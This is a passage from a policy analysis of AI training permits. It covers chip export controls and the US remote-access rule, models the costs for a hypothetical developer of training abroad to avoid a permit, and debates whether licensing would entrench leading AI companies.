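The best evidence that rules affect where developers train comes from China. Since the United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, data centres in Southeast Asia have rented more and more computing capacity to Chinese customers, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. A US rule of October 2023 barred companies from sending chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention renting out the chips' computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

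The Institute for Progress estimated in October that overseas data centres would provide about 24% of China's computing capacity by the end of 2026 and 31% a year later. About three-quarters of that overseas capacity is in Southeast Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, which would be about 18% of China's total at the end of 2026.

Sales records support the same conclusion. Customers with Singapore addresses accounted for 8% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls and 22% in the years after, according to a JPMorgan report described in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. However, a billing address doesn't show where the chips went, and Nvidia stopped publishing the figure in July 2025.

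Cheap power explains part of the region's growth. UA.News cites low electricity costs and good submarine cables as reasons for the boom in the Malaysian state of Johor, which has 16 of the country's 27 new data centres. But these advantages would attract companies from any country, so they don't explain why Chinese customers in particular rent chips there that they cannot buy at home. NDTV Profit also reports that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, sought capacity in Europe, where electricity is generally expensive, so cheap power is unlikely to have been the reason.

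Developers also react to rules they only expect. In early November, Chinese companies were trying to rent Nvidia chips abroad before Washington tightened its restrictions, according to three unnamed people in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). If a government announced a permit law a year in advance, developers might sign foreign contracts before it took effect.

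This evidence probably overstates how readily developers would move to avoid a permit. A Chinese company that kept its training in China could not lawfully buy the best chips, while a company facing a permit could get them after a wait.

The large data centres planned in the Gulf are even weaker evidence about the effects of regulation. In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a project with the Emirati company G42 and others to build one gigawatt of capacity in Abu Dhabi. At two kilowatts per chip, that would power about 500,000 chips, or 36 times what Fenwick needs. The United States had no training permit to avoid then, and it has none now. Better explanations are cheap energy, the wealth of Gulf governments, and those governments' wish to have their own AI infrastructure. A developer that later wanted to avoid a permit could still use those sites, provided the US government kept approving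 chip exports to the region.

### What US law now does about remote access

The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Its limit for Chinese customers equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run and about a year to complete a 10^25 FLOP run. They could finish a run the size of DeepSeek-V3 in about four months, so the rule blocks very large runs more effectively than smaller, efficient ones.

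Customers cannot easily avoid the limit by spreading their work across data centres, because the rule adds together those that share computing work, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner later starts serving a restricted customer. Data centres that served such customers before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. WilmerHale add that the rule makes no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies.

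| Measure | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-access rule | Requires a licence to give Chinese companies large amounts of computing abroad | In force; open for comment until 19 January 2027 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Gives the Commerce Department explicit power over remote access | Passed the House in January; not yet law |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and remote access to them | Negotiators have approved it for the annual defence bill; not yet passed |
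| Cloud Security Act | Lets cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries | Introduced in June |

The AI OVERWATCH Act matters most in the short term because it is attached to the defence bill. According to Lau and colleagues, the updated version would permanently ban China's remote access to the most advanced chips. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* describes a ban of at least 18 months on selling Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips to China. The length of each restriction will depend on the final text.

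The Remote Access Security Act has already affected sales without becoming law. Nvidia warned its customers that the Act could expose both sides to legal action, and said it would not sell to companies that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*. The Cloud Security Act is much weaker because it would allow but not require providers to report to the Commerce Department (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026).

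The November rule had quick effects. Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU* reports that Nvidia told server makers to stop shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, and that some sellers refused to supply any cloud company with Chinese customers. Data centres in Asia that had counted on Chinese customers began offering their chips to American ones. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that the hourly rent for a B300 fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. The figures come from Liquid Compute, a start-up building an exchange for computing capacity, whose chief executive attributes the fall to the new rule.

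The Straits Times points out that Chinese companies can still lease data centres inside the United States. The rule regulates exports, so it does not cover chips that stay in the country.

BIS also claims that serving Chinese companies from third countries has been illegal since 2023. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about past arrangements contestable. A developer that trains abroad therefore risks using an arrangement that looks lawful when the run starts but not three years later.

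### Six months at home or a move abroad

Suppose a developer called Fenwick can either wait six months for a permit at home or train immediately in a country that doesn't require one. The permit law in Fenwick's home country covers only chips located there, so Fenwick can sell the model at home either way.

A six-month wait costs Fenwick about $25 million in salaries for a team of 100. Fenwick avoids paying for idle chips by renting them only after approval, but it falls behind its rivals. To make up for the leaders' growth in that time, it would have to double the size of its training run, which would cost another $200 million. The total is about $225 million, or $1.25 million a day.

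There are no public accounts of what it costs to move a large run, so the figures below are assumptions. Fenwick needs 60 days to find a foreign cluster, check its security and sign contracts. It pays 10% more for chips and $20 million for lawyers, extra security and travel. There is also a 10% chance that something, such as a change in export rules, stops the run and Fenwick loses the $200 million it spent.

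| Cost | Wait six months at home | Train abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries during the delay | $25 million | $8 million |
| Extra computation to make up lost ground | $200 million | $67 million |
| Higher chip rent | None | $20 million |
| Lawyers, security and travel | None | $20 million |
| Risk of losing the run | None | $20 million |
| **Total** | **$225 million** | **$135 million** |

With a six-month wait, moving saves $90 million. The shortest permit delay at which moving pays is:

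**D = M + K/c**

M is the number of days it takes to set up abroad, K is the extra cost of moving, and c is the cost of each day's delay. For Fenwick, D is 60 + 60/1.25, or 108 days. The next table shows D when each assumption is changed in turn, and then the same calculation for an established company.

| Case | Set-up time (M) | Extra cost (K) | Cost per day (c) | Moving pays after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
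| Fenwick, as above | 60 days | $60 million | $1.25 million | 108 days |
| Chips cost the same abroad | 60 days | $40 million | $1.25 million | 92 days |
| Set-up takes six months | 180 days | $60 million | $1.25 million | 228 days |
| Falling behind costs nothing | 60 days | $60 million | $0.14 million | 16 months |
| Established company with foreign sites | 14 days | $10 million | $1.25 million | 22 days |

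The result depends most on the cost of falling behind. If the leaders' training runs stopped growing, or if Fenwick served a niche where being late did little harm, waiting would cost it only salaries, and it would keep its training at home under any plausible permit. No larger run has been publicly reported since Grok 4, so the figure of $1.25 million a day may be too high.

Chip rental prices matter less to the decision to move abroad than they seem to. Fenwick's run takes about 31 million B300-hours, so the fall in rents in November would save it about $16 million, nearly as much as the assumed extra cost of training abroad. But Liquid Compute's index was only $4.55 a year earlier, and the rise since then adds about $80 million to the cost of the run in any country.

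The risk of refusal could matter more than any of these. If a strict agency refused 30% of applicants, and each refused applicant lost $250 million spent on preparation, the expected loss from applying would be $75 million. That is more than the $60 million extra cost of moving, and Fenwick would be better off abroad once the expected wait passed about 48 days.

Under the Center for AI Policy's bill, Fenwick could wait up to 60 days for its training permit and another 60 if it added a feature during the run. If the bill did not apply to training abroad, moving would avoid up to 120 days of waiting, which is just past the break-even point. Fenwick would still need the bill's separate release permit to sell the model at home.

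### A newcomer with no data centres and a company with many

Fenwick's easiest option abroad is to rent from one of the Asian data centres that have lost Chinese customers. The November rule doesn't stop an American company from using them. It also exempts recipients with American headquarters from the new licence requirements for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, if suppliers send BIS monthly reports. But Fenwick has no staff in Asia and has never dealt with the operator, and it might be one of a hundred customers.

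A very young company could go further and incorporate abroad from the start, which would also take it outside a law that applies to domestic developers. It has few employees to relocate and no customers to lose, but its investors may resist and hiring experienced researchers may be harder.

An established company with foreign sites can move a training run abroad and still use its own staff, network and security. It can also keep its domestic chips busy with other work. Its main difficulty is that its foreign chips may already be serving customers, in which case it would have to move or delay that work.

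A 60-day permit would therefore fall between the two break-even points. Fenwick would stay and apply, while an established company could save money by training the same model in another country. But the established company has more to lose if its home government objects, since its headquarters, most of its staff and much of its revenue are in the home country. Officials could investigate it or delay its next product, and the calculation doesn't include these penalties.

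By the earlier estimate, a strict permit at 10^26 FLOP that applied only in the United States would stop about 1.4 entrants a year if none of them trained abroad. If half did, it would stop about 0.7, and the other 0.7 would train without American supervision.

### Closing the way out

The government could license the developer wherever it trains. Fenwick would still need a permit to train in Malaysia, and American courts could punish the company at home if it ignored the law. A test based on the ultimate parent, like the one in the November rule, would stop it from avoiding the permit by training through a foreign subsidiary. But the agency could not inspect a Malaysian data centre without Malaysia's consent, so it would depend on company records and whistleblowers. Founders who had not yet started a company could register it elsewhere, and foreign rivals would never need a permit.

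Barring unpermitted models from sale would cover those rivals too, and would make moving much less attractive. Suppose the model is worth the $450 million that Fenwick spent on preparation and the run, and half of that value comes from customers at home. Losing them would add $225 million to the cost of moving, which would raise the break-even delay from 108 days to 288.

A sales ban has no effect on a developer that keeps the model for its own use, or on a model whose parameters anyone can download. American officials have discussed restricting Chinese models since Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, according to Business Standard, but a ban on sales would not remove copies that people already have. The agency would also have to establish how much computation a foreign developer used, and outside estimates are too rough to show that a model somewhat above the threshold had needed a permit.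 If the foreign models were better, a ban would also leave domestic companies with weaker tools than their competitors abroad.

Governments could instead agree to sell chips only to countries that require permits. This is more plausible than for most goods because American companies design most leading chips, Taiwan makes them, and Dutch and Japanese companies supply essential machines. The MATCH Act, another measure that negotiators have approved for the defence bill, takes a similar approach to chipmaking equipment. According to Eastland, officials would first negotiate with allies and then impose American controls beyond US borders.

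Host countries already face some pressure. The Vanguard USA reports that the US government may impose import restrictions or blacklist companies if countries tolerate evasion of the remote-access rule. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

An international agreement is hard to reach because a country gains investment by staying out, and it gains more as more of its neighbours join. China can also supply its own, weaker chips, and the millions of American chips already installed abroad would keep working. Allies may doubt that Washington will hold to a policy. It restricted chip exports in October 2022 but took 480 days to propose a rule on cloud access, as Welch recounts, and more than four years to restrict remote access. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the remote access rule that BIS published,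 and WilmerHale take this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it.

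## Would permits protect the companies that already lead?

A strict training permit would probably protect the leading AI companies, while a light one would make little difference. By the earlier estimate, about six newcomers a year would attempt a run of 10^26 FLOP if no permit were required. A strict permit would stop about half of them, and a light one about 7%. Critics call this protection of the leading companies entrenchment, and they also fear regulatory capture, in which companies shape their own regulations to suit themselves.

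### Where the advantage comes from

The table compares a newcomer that spends $450 million on its first large model with a leading company. The approval rates are assumptions.

| | Newcomer | Leading company |
|---|---|---|
| A $6 million application | 1.3% of its spending on the model | 0.01% of a $50 billion yearly compute budget |
| Chance of approval | 70% | 95% |
| Average cost of each approved model, if both spend $450 million | $557 million | $463 million |
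| While it waits | Has nothing to sell | Sells its current models and uses its chips for other work |

Paperwork is a small part of the difference at this size, but that would change if a law required every developer to do what the leaders now do voluntarily. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, according to *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative. That is $200 million a year, the price of a 10^26 training run.

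A leading company would also know the regulator better. It would have filed several applications before a newcomer filed its first, and its engineers might have helped design the tests. Khan notes that OpenAI's June 2026 framework would have the government develop its measurement methods with the companies it measures. She adds that an agency free to update its own standards can always be influenced by the most technically capable party it deals with.

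Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, doubt that drug-style approval suits frontier AI, partly because the product is hard to define and the risks are deeply uncertain. When officials can't measure what they are approving, an applicant's reputation will tend to count for more, which puts newcomers at a disadvantage because they haven't built one.

### The case that licensing would fail and still do harm

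In the widely cited *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argue first that governments could not enforce licensing. Malicious developers would ignore the rule, so officials would have to monitor data centres, and more of them as training got cheaper. Their example is Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, which was trained on 384 A100 chips in 60 days at a cost they put below $1 million. They conclude that licensing would help for a few years at most, after which too many people could afford to train such a model for anyone to police them.

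At 40% utilisation, training Falcon took about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1/400 of a 10^26 threshold, so it is weak evidence about the largest runs, which need clusters that cloud providers can hardly overlook. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that licensing only the most powerful models might be more feasible. Their prediction about time has held up better, though "a few years" was too long an estimate if the compute needed for a capability falls tenfold within seven months to two years.

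Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models. Thousands of apps built on one model would share its security flaws, and a job applicant might be rejected by the same hiring tool at every company. The few developers would decide what chatbots may say, influence what users believe, and dismiss critics as uninformed outsiders. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather have academics, companies and non-profits all build and evaluate leading models. Howard (2023) likewise warns in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that licensing would concentrate power in unsustainable ways.

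The two arguments conflict, because a permit that nobody can enforce would not protect the leading companies. Both can be right only if some developers obey and others don't. That is plausible, since an American start-up with investors and customers would apply for a permit, while a criminal group or a foreign developer would not. Permits would then hold back the entrants that officials have least reason to fear. The danger of everyone relying on one model looks smaller than in 2023, because customers can now choose open models that trail the leaders by only four to eight months.

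### Can officials use a permit to control what models say?

Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, argues that officials can extract concessions from a company that needs their approval to earn revenue. They might begin by asking for safeguards against cyberweapons, and a later administration might ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, points to China, where registration and security checks began as light requirements but regulators later began withholding approval until a model's safety and ideology satisfied them.

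He is writing about review before release, when officials can read what a model produces. Officials reviewing a training permit would have less to object to, because the model doesn't exist yet. They could still attach conditions about training data or favour applicants they like. Such favouritism would be easier at an agency that scores reputation, as the Center for AI Policy's bill would require.

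The American evidence comes from a country with no permit law. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider "presidential regulation", such as June's restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI, less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes. A permit law with published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal could give officials less leverage than they have now. But appeals help only if they are fast, and a newcomer with 90 days of rented chips can less easily afford a lawsuit than Anthropic could afford to negotiate.

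### Three replies from defenders of permits

Defenders say that a high threshold exempts almost everyone. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number of American companies building frontier systems at five to ten. A threshold that only those companies cross would spare researchers and small firms the paperwork, but it could still entrench the leaders, because a challenger would need a permit at about the size where it starts to threaten them. Khan calls the audits and tests in OpenAI's framework a "tollbooth" that a start-up meets as it tries to reach the frontier.

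The cost of computing has already concentrated the industry, which is why the estimate starts with only six newcomers. Because there are so few, losing three of them would matter more to competition than losing three out of a hundred.

Permits can burden leading companies more than newcomers, because leaders train more large models and would apply more often. If each of their runs started 60 days late and they couldn't use the wait productively, they could lose two months of a four-to-eight-month lead over followers who train below the threshold. Permits might therefore protect the leaders from rivals that need very large runs while helping rivals that don't, including Chinese developers, to catch up.

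Being refused a permit would also be expensive for a leading company. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and can't cancel most of it, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. It could use idle training chips to serve customers, but only if there were enough demand.

### What the leading companies have asked for

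In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to grant and revoke licences for "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), he said a compute threshold, which might have to move up or down, would be the easiest way to draw the line, but he preferred one based on abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents. He wanted the regulatory pressure to fall mostly on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and not on start-ups, open-source developers or independent researchers.

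Senator Cory Booker asked Altman whether concentration in the AI industry was dangerous. Altman said it had dangers but also benefits, such as giving officials fewer companies to watch. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who also supported licensing, warned at the same hearing that heavy burdens could "keep out the little players". IBM's witness opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, took a position similar to Altman's soon afterwards, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*.

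By May 2025, Altman was telling senators that ill-considered rules must not slow down American AI (Fortune, 2025). The companies' positions have since diverged.

| Date | Proposal | Could the government stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI: a licence for the most capable systems | Yes, by refusing or withdrawing the licence |
| June 2026 | OpenAI: a mandatory test before release | No |
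| June 2026 | Anthropic: testing modelled on aviation safety | Yes, before or after release |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei: risk assessment before training, with limits tied to safeguards | Yes, including during development |

Anthropic published its June framework alongside Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The November proposal comes closest to a training permit. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that under it the government could block a model's training or use if its abilities pass set limits and its safeguards have not kept up. Amodei also suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. He rejects a full pause, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

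Nvidia has been more concerned with open-weight models, and in July it organised an open letter against limits on them. Masnick (2026) writes on the technology blog Techdirt that OpenAI and Google signed days later, after people noticed their absence, and that Anthropic did not sign. Meta does not appear to have taken a public position on training permits. NDTV Profit lists Meta and Nvidia among the six companies that signed September's voluntary White House accord.

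#### What self-interest explains

A leading company that cared only about its position would want rules that were expensive for challengers but never stopped its own products, federal law that overrode stricter state laws, and protection from lawsuits. OpenAI's framework partly fits this description. Its test could not block a release, and the framework would override state laws on the same risks. But it gives companies no blanket protection from liability for severe harms, and a test that cannot block anyone would do little to keep newcomers out.

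Self-interest explains less of Anthropic's position. Under Amodei's November proposal, states could pass stricter rules, and companies that followed the federal ones could still face lawsuits. The waiting period would affect only companies whose models are good enough to help build better ones, so it would restrict Anthropic before it restricted a start-up. InfoCom also reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend).

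Other parts of the proposal would help Anthropic commercially. Amodei wants to stop chip shipments to China, cut off remote access to chips from there, and crack down on distillation, all of which would slow the closest followers. The company's draft bill also set a high standard for blocking a model.

The American Conservative, responding to Amodei's earlier essay, thinks his rules would create a cartel and strangle new companies. President Trump found the leaders' requests baffling for the opposite reason. He asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", as quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

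Opponents of licensing have interests too, since Nvidia sells more chips when more companies train models. A company can also believe a danger is real and profit from the rule against it. Lawmakers can learn more from the details of a proposal than from companies' motives. Those details include who pays for the tests and whether the government can deny a permit to the company that drafted the proposal.

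### Open models and university groups

University groups are far below the usual thresholds. A university with 500 H100s running all year at 40% utilisation would perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so it would need 16 years to reach 10^26. None of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 was a university. However, the same 500 H100s would take only 14 hours to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's proposed treaty would begin requiring approval.

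Meta, NVIDIA and Z.ai have all published models' parameters, and each has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. DeepSeek's V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 stayed below that level. A permit requirement starting at 10^26 operations would probably cover few open models today, though the newest ones have no reliable public compute estimates.

Permit conditions could affect developers who release their model weights more than the threshold does. ControlAI would require a shutdown plan, which no developer could carry out on copies that other people had downloaded. If an agency applied that condition to the finished model, it would in effect ban the release of weights for models above the threshold. Universities would then lose access to the strongest models they could study and modify, even though they had never needed a permit themselves.

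### Rules that leave room for newcomers

**Public computing.** A government could lend applicants computing capacity. Paying for a whole 10^26 run for each of six newcomers would cost about $1.2 billion a year. Paying only for the test runs that help forecast a model's abilities, at 1% and 10% of full size, would cost about $22 million per applicant. The total of $130 million is still more than twice the $50 million in the Romney bill for its licensing office. Lending capacity would also give officials another favour to grant or withhold.

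If the agency ran the safety tests itself and charged nothing, a newcomer would not have to build a testing team or hire an auditor. The government has some experience with this. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release since 2024, according to Loesel. To be fair to newcomers, the agency would also have to explain its methods to them, at least where doing so would not help anyone cheat. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has proposed an industry body modelled on the one that oversees US stockbrokers, and Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Altman praised the idea. Incumbents could dominate such a body. In November Amodei warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

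Default approval, which treats a missed deadline as approval, helps newcomers most because delays hurt them most. But it also lets the leaders' largest runs through whenever the agency falls behind. A law could limit default approval to runs that use no more compute than it took to train a model that has been on sale for a year without causing serious harm. Fenwick would probably qualify, but a record-breaking run would not. This safeguard would weaken each year as better training methods produce more capable models from the same amount of compute.

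Ramzanali and Lenhart want one expert agency to enforce safety testing and encourage competition. Those aims could conflict if the only company challenging the leaders were a newcomer that was careless about safety. A separate antitrust authority could instead compare how long newcomers and leaders wait for permits and how often the agency refuses each group. With perhaps four newcomers applying a year, there would be too few cases for a useful statistical comparison, so reviewers would have to read the individual decisions.

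Ball and Ramakrishnan would replace the compute threshold with one based on company size, such as yearly spending on AI research or computing. A newcomer could then train its first large model before the full rules applied to it, and leading companies could not avoid them by training smaller models.

In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, suggests giving leading companies the antitrust protection they want for cooperating on security if they publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after the models pass independent risk tests. A permit law could attach the same publishing condition to the leaders' permits. Newcomers could then build on a strong model without a large training run, though their rivals would decide how good that model was.
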